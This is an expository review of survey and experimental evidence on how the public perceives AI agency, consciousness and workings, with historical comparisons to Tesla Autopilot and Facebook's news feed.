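Most of this fits the goal-pursuit prediction. The agent scored slightly higher than the chatbot on agency. Replika, which expresses emotion and offers friendship, had no more perceived agency than ChatGPT but somewhat more perceived experience. Jennie is the clearest case, with the highest perceived experience of any AI (16.9 out of 100) and the lowest perceived agency (21.9). Emotional cues made people more willing to believe that a machine feels without also persuading them that it plans.

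The exception is Sophia, a robot whose agency people rated above that of all three chatbots in the study. Its description lists simple conversations, speeches and humanlike gestures, none of which takes much planning. People may therefore see a humanlike body as evidence of goals even when they don't see talk or sympathy that way.

Another result suggests that perceived agency may not follow autonomy. Apart from Cicero, the AI in which participants saw the most agency was AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi and can do nothing outside a board game. The Roomba vacuum cleaner moves around people's homes without help, yet participants rated its agency lower than AlphaZero's by at least a medium margin. They seem to have rated strategic skill rather than freedom to act. If so, people could see more agency in a brilliant chat assistant than in a mediocre agent with access to a bank account.

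Agency scores were also low for every AI. Even Cicero scored only 39.4, and AgentGPT's score did not differ significantly from a chicken's, even though participants had read that it achieves "complex goals" just before answering a question about working towards goals. Its small advantage over ChatGPT may partly reflect participants repeating what they had just read. Participants gave a corporation far more agency than any AI, so people do attribute agency to some things without a face.

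There is also little evidence that perceived agency rises automatically as AI improves. In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, participants rated the robot Kismet's agency between that of a chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old girl. In the 2025 study, participants rated all 14 AI systems well below a chimpanzee, although ChatGPT can do far more than Kismet could. The two studies used different questions, scales and samples, so people may not have come to see less agency in machines. But if perceived agency simply rose with ability, lower ratings for the newer systems would be surprising.

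Ladak and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. This gives some support to the social-cue prediction, since the participants saw conversation and no action. However, the replies were also competent, which may have impressed the participants.

### Presenting a chatbot as a companion

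Chen and colleagues tested the effect of describing the same technology in different ways. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to four groups of just under 120 each. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The fourth group watched no video. The videos, which matched Dennett's three stances, presented the models as machines that predict the next word, as tools with many uses, or as companions to talk to. Everyone then rated the models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

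The companion video raised the ratings, and the machine and tool videos did not change them noticeably. Chen and colleagues sorted the 40 capacities into three groups by factor analysis:

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The cognitive and emotional ratings both rose by about half a point. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were inferring capacities beyond those in the video. Unlike in the ratings of Replika, a social cue here affected more than the feelings people attributed to the machine. Pauketat and colleagues similarly found that describing an AI as sentient made people think it was more autonomous.

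This result fits the social-cue prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the companion video combined two cues. It followed the intentional stance, so it presented language models as having agency and intentions as well as being good company. Either message could have raised the cognitive ratings. A video about an agent that pursues a goal without offering companionship could have separated the two, but none of the three videos showed an AI working on its own.

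The groups of capacities do not match the division between agency and experience either. "Having intentions" and "having free will" fell among the emotional capacities, which averaged 1.75 across all participants. An earlier version, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), used categories from previous research and put "working toward a goal" and "making choices" with perception and thought, a category that averaged 4.68. Category averages are only weak evidence of how people rated a single item. Still, many people may believe that a language model can work toward a goal but not that it intends anything. If so, "perceived agency" covers two beliefs, and only the belief about goals matters for predicting what an agent will do.

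Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025, using ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. Overall, ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, even though AI had improved, while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed. They suggest that the drop might reflect growing familiarity, but they also recruited the second sample differently, screening people by how much they used language models instead of how much they knew about AI.

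In the repeat, some participants first answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model, Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities at 5.41, against 5.83 for those who had not. A few minutes with an unreliable chatbot removed much of the increase the video had produced. Theta's inconsistency did not make people see more mind in it, although the example of the car that won't start suggests it might have. This may be because people take wrong answers as a sign of incompetence but see a will in a machine that seems to refuse to obey.

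### Changing only the words

Critics often blame misconceptions about AI on phrases such as "the model thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of 815 Americans run between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The articles on each topic came in two versions, one with wording that describes AI in human terms and one without. For instance, a sentence about what nobody fully understands refers to "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the first version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the second.

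They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data:

BF = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor well above 1 is evidence for an effect, and one well below 1 is evidence against it. It can therefore distinguish evidence that the wording had no effect from a lack of evidence because the study was too small. With both topics combined, twelve of the thirteen outcomes gave evidence that the wording made no difference, and the thirteenth was inconclusive.

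A fifth group read articles about the dangers of AI in their original wording. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). So people can change their minds in one sitting, but these readers responded to what the articles claimed, not to verbs like "think". The articles may also have led them to describe a chatbot in more human terms when they wrote about one afterwards, but the evidence for this is weak (Bayes factor 2.7).

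The experiment is less informative about perceived agency than it looks, because Hou and colleagues did not ask whether AI plans or feels. Their closest questions were how responsible an AI system is for harm, compared with its user and developer, and whether humans might lose control of AI. For language models, the results on both were inconclusive. Even the articles about danger produced no clear change on either question, so it is possible that no short text would have changed these answers.

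The result is therefore consistent with that of Chen and colleagues, who used the companion video to change what people heard about language models, including what they are for, and then asked about mental capacities. Hou and colleagues changed the vocabulary and asked about society. For companies that sell agents, this suggests that calling a product "autonomous" will change opinion less than explaining that it can spend money while its owner is asleep.

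### What descriptions leave out

All three experiments described the systems to participants, which removed one possible cause of a lag, that people fail to notice a system pursuing goals. Participants who read about AgentGPT were told that it carried out tasks autonomously, so in the formula above they noticed all of g. The result suggests how people weigh goal pursuit once they know about it, but it can't show whether they would notice it in an agent processing their refund. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have answered differently if they had encountered the systems directly, especially as several were unfamiliar to them.

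People look for a mind when something surprises them, which is the best reason to expect them to recognize agents quickly. A two-sentence summary of AgentGPT contains no surprises, so reading one doesn't test this. A fair test would give some people a working agent and others a chatbot, let the agent take an unexpected route to its goal, and vary separately how much it talks and how much of its work the user can see. It would measure both what people say and what they do, such as how often they check on the agent.

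Hou and colleagues measured opinions within a single session, and they note that wording might matter more after years of exposure. Chen and colleagues collected data at two dates, but from different people each time. Neither design can show how long a belief takes to change, so neither can be used to estimate τ.

These ratings also don't show whose knowledge of what agents do is out of date. One person might give AgentGPT 10 out of 100 for agency because software "can't really have goals", but know exactly which accounts an agent can open and how long it runs. Another might answer 80 because ChatGPT sounds thoughtful, but not know that agents can buy things. Judged by these ratings, the second person would seem more up to date.

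## What the public knows and believes about AI now

Nearly all adults in the United States and Britain have heard of AI, and most Americans know what a chatbot does. Far fewer know how one works, and a sizeable minority suspect that it has intentions or feelings. Pollsters have asked about these beliefs for several years, but nearly always about chatbots or AI in general, so most of the evidence on what people believe about AI agents is indirect.

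### Awareness

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which gives the full results of the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, includes a series tracking how much Americans say they have heard or read about AI.

| Survey | Heard a lot | Heard at least a little |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 85% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 90% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 94% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 95% |
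| February 2026 | 48% | 96% |

The share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points with each survey until June 2025, and then by only 1 point. Part of the slowdown may come from a change to the question. Until 2025, Pew Research Center introduced it with a sentence explaining that AI learns tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech. Pew dropped that sentence in 2026, so the last two figures are not strictly comparable.

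A second survey also found awareness flat in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel, which means that the centre goes back to the same people. It interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 of them took part both times. Most pollsters question a new sample each time, so some of the change between two polls comes from who happened to answer. A panel reduces that error. If n people answer twice, their answers have a standard deviation of s both times, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average change is

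SE = s√(2(1 − r)/n)

With two separate samples of the same size, r is zero. For Annenberg's question about how much people had heard about AI, r was 0.56, which makes the error about a third smaller than it would be with separate samples. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount still showed no clear change, at 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer.

A correlation of 0.56 is not high for such a simple question. Many people must have given a different answer after four months without having learned or forgotten much, so small changes in awareness figures deserve little weight. Awareness can even appear to fall. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who had heard nothing about ChatGPT rose from 27% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2024, then fell to 20% a year later.

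Some opinions changed even though awareness stayed flat. Between the two Annenberg interviews, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, although views on regulation barely moved. People can see a data centre going up near their home and form an opinion about it without learning anything new about what AI does.

By this measure the public has kept up with the technology, but 96% of people have already heard of AI, so the figure can barely rise further. People who have since heard of a new kind of AI would give the same answer as before.

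British surveys also find that nearly everyone has heard of AI. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The tide is changing* (2023) reported 95%, up from 89% in the previous wave, according to Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI*. A separate survey, the UK government's *AI skills for life and work*, reported 97%, but only 17% thought they could explain AI in detail, while 63% thought they could partially explain it.

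Questions about particular uses of AI are more informative. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* found very different levels of awareness among British adults:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% |
| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 61% |
| Deciding who is eligible for a loan | 24% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% |
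| Welfare assessments | 18% |

Personal contact can't explain this order, since far more people in Britain have applied for a loan than have ridden in a driverless car. Driverless cars get a lot of publicity and are easy to picture, while a loan assessment happens inside a bank's computer system. An agent that handles refunds is more like the loan system than the car.

Chatbots, by contrast, have become much better known. In February 2026, 44% of Americans had heard a lot about them, up from 28% in August 2024. Still, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, 13% had heard nothing about chatbots.

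When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what kind of AI came to mind, chatbots were also the most common answer, at 29%, compared with 8% for robots or science fiction, 7% for images and videos, and 6% for generative AI or language models. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, or at most about 25 of the 5,119 people surveyed.

Many more people may have heard of agents than that last figure suggests. Fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars too, and Americans have surely heard of those. People answer such a question with whatever is most familiar, and someone who uses the agent inside ChatGPT might say "ChatGPT". The figure does show that agents are not the standard example of AI.

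No pollster seems to have published a figure for how many people have heard of AI agents, or for how that number has changed. The closest may be a YouGov poll that asked Americans whether they would let an AI shop for them. More than half (56%) would not let it do so at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. But people can answer that question without knowing that AI shopping agents already exist. The public is probably behind on agents, since chatbots are much more familiar, but nobody has the data to say by how many years.

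### Understanding

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults about how AI works. Mishra (2026) reanalysed their data in *How do people think AI works?* Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Another 5% thought that chatbots mainly play video games, 5% that they control robots and 4% that they manage spreadsheets. Managing spreadsheets is the wrong answer for a chatbot, but some agents do it, so the answer would have been hard to mark wrong if the question had asked about "AI" instead of "chatbots".

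Respondents did much worse on what happens after someone asks the AI a question.

| What the AI does | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Has a person in the background write the answer | 6% |

Word prediction is the answer that Mishra counts as correct. If everyone had guessed among the four, 25% would have got it right. A standard correction for guessing assumes that a share k of people know the answer and the rest choose at random, so that

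0.28 = k + (1 − k)/4

This gives k = 0.04, meaning that only 4% knew the answer. But people clearly weren't choosing at random, since 45% picked the database and only 6% picked the hidden writer. Many seem to believe that a chatbot works like a search engine.

Respondents did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. Thirty-nine percent chose the correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents were especially likely to choose the rules. Rules and prewritten scripts describe many of the help-desk chatbots that companies used before ChatGPT, so some people who chose these answers may accurately remember an older technology. Others may just assume that AI works like other software they know. Only the first group's mistake is a lag in the sense used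 here, and the survey can't distinguish the two groups.

The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and Google's AI Mode compares today's flights, which requires information the model could not have learned in training. The model still generates its reply a piece at a time, and it can misreport what the search found. But a user who sees a list of sources under the answer has some reason to think the chatbot looked it up.

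Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct misconceptions about how they work. Among regular users in the Searchlight data, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as everyone else. Of users, 49% knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the AI has made up, compared with 52% of non-users, a difference too small to mean much.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the same pattern with more questions. In July 2026, researchers asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%. Random guessing would have averaged 50% if respondents had to choose between the two answers every time.

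Daily users averaged 49%, yet 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. Daily users may have been more confident to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that use raised their confidence. But the trend over time fits her conclusion. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who said they understood the basics rose from 50% to 59%.

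Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts will trust it too much. Polls on trust give only limited support for this. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. The share who trusted it had hardly changed in a year. People who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may still doubt that the database is accurate.

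The picture of AI as a database roughly fits what people think AI is good at. In a poll that Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026) summarised in August, 44% of Americans thought AI was better than people at questions needing factual knowledge, and 18% thought it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% thought it was worse. For creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% thought it was worse.

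Naam showed that AI does much better on METR's tasks than in companies' own research. Whether the 28% who thought AI was worse at complex reasoning are out of date therefore depends on which of these is the standard.

None of these questions is directly about autonomy, but a question in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a British survey from April, comes closer. Of 2,000 members of the public, 32% thought AI was mainly replacing workers at present and 24% thought it was mainly assisting them. Of 506 employers asked a similar question about their own organisations, 15% said it was mainly replacing workers and 54% said it was mainly assisting them.

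If the employers are right, the public overestimates how often AI already does whole jobs alone. The comparison may be unreliable, because the employers answered only for their own organisations and may prefer not to say that they are replacing staff, while the public had the whole economy in mind. Replacing a worker also differs from acting without approval, since a company can cut five jobs and have a sixth person check everything the AI does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people always underestimate AI. Someone may overestimate how many jobs AI has replaced without knowing that an agent can make a payment.

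Public understanding has kept up with what chatbots are for but lags on how they work. The best evidence on whether people understand how agents work is still the small study by Shome and colleagues, in which even frequent chatbot users misunderstood what an agent was asking of them. People in a national sample would probably do no better.

### Feelings and consciousness

One of the few surveys to ask repeatedly whether AI can feel is the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which began in 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared the first wave, from before ChatGPT, with one from 2023 and found a statistically significant change in only nine of 93 comparisons. People's perception of minds in AI did increase over those two years, from a surprisingly high starting level (Pauketat 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). ChatGPT's arrival therefore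 seems to have strengthened beliefs about machine minds that many people already held.

The next wave, in November and December 2024, put the same questions to two groups of Americans. One was a sample of 1,099 people matched to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other was 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report whether each group thought that sentient AI already existed:

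| Answer | Census-matched sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 11% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| No | 45% | 64% |

The Prolific group and the census-matched sample differed on 82% of the survey's questions, and the Prolific group saw less mind in AI overall. Many studies of mind perception recruit through Prolific, so they may understate how much mind the general public sees in AI. In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the census-matched sample. Something other than this greater experience must explain the Prolific group's lower ratings, because the researchers found that people with more exposure to AI saw more mind in it.

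If no current AI is sentient, as most experts believe, then the 17% who think some AI is sentient are ahead of the technology, and the 45% who think none is are level with it. That is a smaller error than headlines sometimes suggest. The 38% who were not sure, more than twice as many as the believers, are neither clearly ahead nor behind.

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming got a much higher figure. In their survey of 300 Americans, two-thirds thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo. Colombatto concludes that for most of the public, AI consciousness is "already a reality".

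The result doesn't quite support this. "Some degree" of consciousness includes a very small degree, so a person who attributes that much to ChatGPT may be expressing doubt more than belief. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 55% of people either said yes or were not sure. That is much closer to two-thirds than 17% is, which suggests that people in the two surveys held fairly similar views but the doubtful ones were counted differently.

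Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious. This agrees with the AIMS finding on exposure, and the belief is hard to explain as ignorance that experience will correct. In both studies, though, people who already saw a mind in AI may have sought it out more.

### Intentions

Intentions are more closely related to perceived agency than feelings are, and opinion is divided on whether AI has intentions. In September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* asked 353 American adults about their main AI assistant. Thirty-seven percent thought it probably or definitely had intentions, 47% thought it probably or definitely did not, and 16% were not sure.

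The lead for "no" is less secure than it looks. When two answers to the same question have shares p and q in a sample of n people, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE = √((p + q − (p − q)²)/n)

With these figures, the standard error is about 4.9 points. Verasight gives a margin of error of 6.8 points for a single answer. That is about 1.3 times the margin for a simple random sample of this size, presumably because of weighting. Multiplying by 1.3 raises the standard error to about 6.3 points and makes the 95% margin about 12. A ten-point lead is within that margin, so Americans could be evenly divided.

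People may also mean different things by "intentions". One person might mean that the assistant keeps trying until the booking goes through, which is true of some agents and could be checked by an observer. Another might mean that it has motives of its own and hides them from the user. Both people would count towards the 37%, so we can't tell from that figure whether public perception is ahead of the agents in use.

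In April 2026, Mathur, Liang and colleagues surveyed 200 Americans through Prolific for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026). Half of the participants used chatbots every day. 63.5% agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence, roughly the ability to read a situation and respond suitably. But participants split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and neutrality on whether agents "act with purpose and follow their own intentions". That was one of eight statements, and it had the lowest average rating, 2.94 out of 5.

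The belief that AI is socially intelligent was only loosely connected to the belief that it has purposes of its own (a rank correlation of 0.37). It was more strongly connected to the belief that AI recognises and responds to emotions (0.64). When people described what made an agent seem socially intelligent, or what would, 36% mentioned how well it handled a conversation, 31.5% its humanlike way of communicating, and just under a quarter its competence at tasks. They were judging the AI by what it did, and most did not assume that it wanted anything.

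This is similar to what Ladak and colleagues found for Replika, whose emotional manner raised its perceived experience without raising its perceived agency. However, Mathur and colleagues use "AI agent" to cover chatbots and robots. Participants who had encountered a socially intelligent agent could classify it as a chatbot, a humanoid robot or another kind of robot, and 97% chose chatbot. So the participants were mostly thinking of chatbots, and the even split on intentions may not hold for software that logs in to websites and buys things, which fits none of these categories well.

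### Expectations about future AI

People who know little about how AI works still expect it to advance very quickly. Pauketat and colleagues report that, across the AIMS surveys, the American public expects sentient AI, general intelligence and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within two to five years. Counted from the end of 2024, the shortest of those periods is ending now and the longest runs to the end of 2029.

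Other surveys suggest that people see AI moving fast. In Britain, King's College London found that 56% thought it at least fairly likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Anthropic's chief executive predicted in 2025. In the United States, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

People with these expectations don't seem complacent, but their forecasts are a poor guide to what they know about AI today. A person can expect superintelligence by 2029, perhaps because of films or the news, without knowing that an agent can already buy a plane ticket. Such a person always sees the danger as a few years away and may not think of it when asked about today's products.

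Attitudes toward AI have not kept changing as fast as people expect the technology to change. Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 32 countries, found that attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT appeared, and have moved little since. This result doesn't measure perception lag, because people's excitement or nervousness about AI doesn't show how accurately they understand it. But if beliefs about what AI does followed the same course, the lag τ would grow by one year every year while P(t) stayed fixed and the systems kept improving, until something made people revise their beliefs.

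### A database with a mind

Nearly half of Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, yet over a third of people in another sample think their assistant has intentions, and two-thirds in a separate sample think ChatGPT is conscious to some degree. These results seem to conflict, because people don't usually attribute intentions to a database.

They may be mostly different people. If a share a of the public holds one belief and a share b holds another, the share that holds both must lie between

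max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

If 45% of people hold the database belief and 37% hold the intentions belief, anywhere from zero to 37% could hold both. If the beliefs were unrelated, about 17% would hold both (0.45 × 0.37). Only Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds would guarantee an overlap, of at least 12%, and that assumes figures from separate samples, taken at different times, apply to the same population. A survey that asked the same people both questions would show how large the overlap is.

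People who hold both beliefs aren't necessarily confused. A librarian looks things up and also has a mind. A chatbot user might think that the facts come from a database while something in the machine understands the question and decides how to word the answer. In Dennett's terms, this person takes the design stance towards the information and the intentional stance towards the conversation. Nothing in the chat window contradicts either view, because it shows a fluent reply but doesn't show how the model produced it.

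There is little evidence that learning how language models work weakens people's belief that the models have minds. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the video about next-word prediction did not noticeably change how much mind people saw in language models. Heavier use of ChatGPT is associated with more belief that it is conscious, but regular users know no more than others about how it works. Beliefs about how the models work and about whether they have minds seem to rest on different evidence, so a campaign could teach the public about word prediction without changing opinions about machine minds.

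Many respondents may also be forming their answers on the spot, since few people need to decide whether a chatbot is conscious before a pollster asks them. Annenberg's respondents were inconsistent even about how much they had heard of AI, and there is no reason to expect steadier answers about its inner life. Respondents can easily grant a chatbot a little consciousness when a question offers degrees of it, or choose "not sure" when that is an option.

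Both pictures also leave out agents' ability to act without a new prompt. A database does nothing until someone queries it, and a chatbot with feelings still waits for the next message. Neither would lead a person to expect software that opens an airline's website overnight and pays with a stored card. But Pauketat, Shank and colleagues found a link between AI seeming sentient and seeming autonomous, so someone who wrongly believes that ChatGPT has feelings may be slightly readier to accept that an agent can work unsupervised than someone who correctly denies it any feelings and thinks of it as a better search engine.

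## How understanding followed earlier automated systems

Surveys about AI agents are too recent to show how long people take to understand a new kind of automation, but two older technologies have a longer record. Many people overestimated driver-assistance systems, which steer a car and control its speed while the driver supervises. Public perception lagged behind Facebook's news feed, as many users didn't know that an algorithm picked which posts they saw.

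### Cars that seemed to drive themselves

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere without human help. Tesla's Autopilot and its early rivals are Level 2 systems, which handle steering and speed together but require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2016, a driver using Autopilot died in a crash with a tractor-trailer in Florida.

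In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers nationwide by phone. Each driver heard the names of two Level 2 systems, picked at random from five, and said what they thought would be safe to do while using them (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name?*). Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name (IIHS 2019, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*). Around 800 people judged each name, so a 15-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

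People made the opposite mistake about Cadillac's Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that only 27% thought it was safe to let go.

AAA (2018), the American federation of motor clubs, asked 1,003 adults a more direct question that October, and 40% expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. Younger people were more likely to overestimate the systems, with 59% of Millennials expecting this compared with 27% of Baby Boomers, according to Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Overestimating Safety Tech Capabilities*. AAA also tested four cars with such systems. When the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle,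 the driver had to step in to avoid a crash in three of the four cars.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the IIHS survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. IIHS later surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports the results, which are shown here beside the answers of drivers who had only heard the names of such systems.

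| System | General drivers: safe to take hands off the wheel (2018) | Regular users: comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

The two questions differ, so only the order of the systems is comparable. Super Cruise ranked last of these three among people who knew only the name and first among people who drove with it. Much of this is probably because the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods and its commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, which may explain some of the gap.

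The AAA Foundation ran an experiment to measure how wording affects drivers' expectations. The Roanoke Star's *New Research Indicates Marketing of Driver Assist Technologies May Be Misleading* (2020) reports that 90 people drove the same car. Half were told that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and got upbeat training about its capabilities, while the other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and got training with a different emphasis. The two groups formed different expectations of the car. Because the name and the training changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the name alone.

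### After the crashes and recalls

By early 2023, Autopilot crashes had been in the news for years. That February, US regulators pressed Tesla into recalling nearly 363,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" system, as WTOP's *AAA: Drivers grow more fearful of self-driving cars* (2023) reports. AAA's survey that year seemed to show that people understood such systems better. Only 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car alone, down from 40%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: 'Apprehension' Up Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

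But the 2023 question included the words "without any supervision", which were not in the 2018 version. Someone who thought Autopilot drove the car while the driver kept watch could have said yes in 2018 and no in 2023 without changing their mind. Nearly one in ten drivers still believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept.

The market research firm J.D. Power, working with MIT, has a longer series that asks vehicle owners which descriptions fit a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". In the first wave, JD Power (2021) offered seven descriptions, two of them correct. Only 37% chose a correct one, and 55% chose a description of driver assistance. JD Power's *Fully Automated, Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) found that 35% answered correctly a year later. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that the share then rose to 43% in 2024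 and 58% in 2026.

Most of that rise came after 2024, when robotaxis were spreading to more American cities. Batur and Pendyala (2026), in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March. Eighty-one percent knew that companies offered driverless rides, but only 7% had taken one. Driverless taxis may have given people something to compare their own cars with. The timing fits this explanation, but none of these surveys tested it.

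Public overestimates of a technology can also become more accurate because the technology improves, even if people learn nothing new. In 2023, JD Power found that more people than before thought fully automated vehicles were already available. Nobody could buy one, but by 2025 robotaxis were carrying passengers in several cities, which made the belief partly true.

Attitudes followed a different course from knowledge. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on annual surveys of about 2,000 drivers. Trust in Level 2 systems rose over the six years despite the crashes, while trust in driverless cars and comfort with robotaxis fell, perhaps because of news coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels of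 automation before answering, so the surveys can't show what they knew beforehand.

Even owners know little about the limits of their cars. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, gave 2,267 recent buyers true-or-false statements about two systems. Buyers got about 65% of the statements right for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Guessing would have scored 50%, so after the same correction as in the chatbot quiz, buyers knew only about 30% of the answers. About 31% weren't sure whether the cruise control in their own car worked in stop-and-go traffic. The sample came from a crowdsourcing website, so it may not represent all buyers.

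### A feed that seemed complete

Facebook launched its news feed in 2006. Seven years later, from April to November 2013, a University of Illinois team studied 40 Facebook users in its lab, according to Social Science Space. Among other questions, the team asked participants whether a public post by an imagined friend called Sarah would appear in their feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, concluded from the answers that 25 of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered posts.

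These users had other explanations for the posts they missed. Some thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Others thought a friend had stopped posting, had left Facebook, or didn't feel close enough to share things with them. The researchers then showed each participant their own feed beside everything their friends had posted, and several realised they had misjudged a friendship because the software had left out a friend's posts.

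A sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate. The researchers did not choose participants at random, but even if they had, the 95% margin of error would have been about 15 points. So the true share of unaware users might have been slightly under half or more than three-quarters.

The 15 people in the study who knew that Facebook filtered their feed had not been members longer than the others. They opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for the unaware, and all of them had used the settings that change what the feed shows. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. Seven reasoned that there was too much material for the feed to show everything. Only three had learned of the filtering from other people or the news. Curious people may be more likely both to adjust settings and to notice filtering, so using the settings may not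 have made them aware of it.

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* reports a survey from May and June 2018 that included 3,413 American Facebook users. Fifty-three percent of them still said they did not understand why the feed included some posts and left out others. This question is harder than the one in Illinois, because a person can know that an algorithm picks the posts without knowing how. The answers also depend on people's own opinion of their understanding, which may be too high.

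Among users aged 18 to 29, 59% said they had a good understanding of the feed, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over. The age pattern for cars was the reverse, with younger people more easily misled by the names of systems that were advertised rather than hidden like the feed. Being comfortable with technology may help people notice automation without stopping them from expecting too much of it.

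### Years from first use to majority understanding

These surveys allow rough estimates of how long a majority took to understand each system. The share of respondents who understood what full automation means rose from 43% in J.D. Power's 2024 survey to 58% in its 2026 survey. If it rose steadily, it passed 50% in about 2025, nine years after Autopilot's Florida crash. For the feed, the surveys give only minimum delays.

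| What people had to understand | In use by | Share who understood | Years to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems like Autopilot do not drive the car alone | 2016 | at most 60% in 2018 | perhaps 2 |
| What counts as a fully automated car | 2016 | 43% in 2024, 58% in 2026 | about 9 |
| The feed filters posts | 2006 | 37.5% in 2013 | probably more than 7 |
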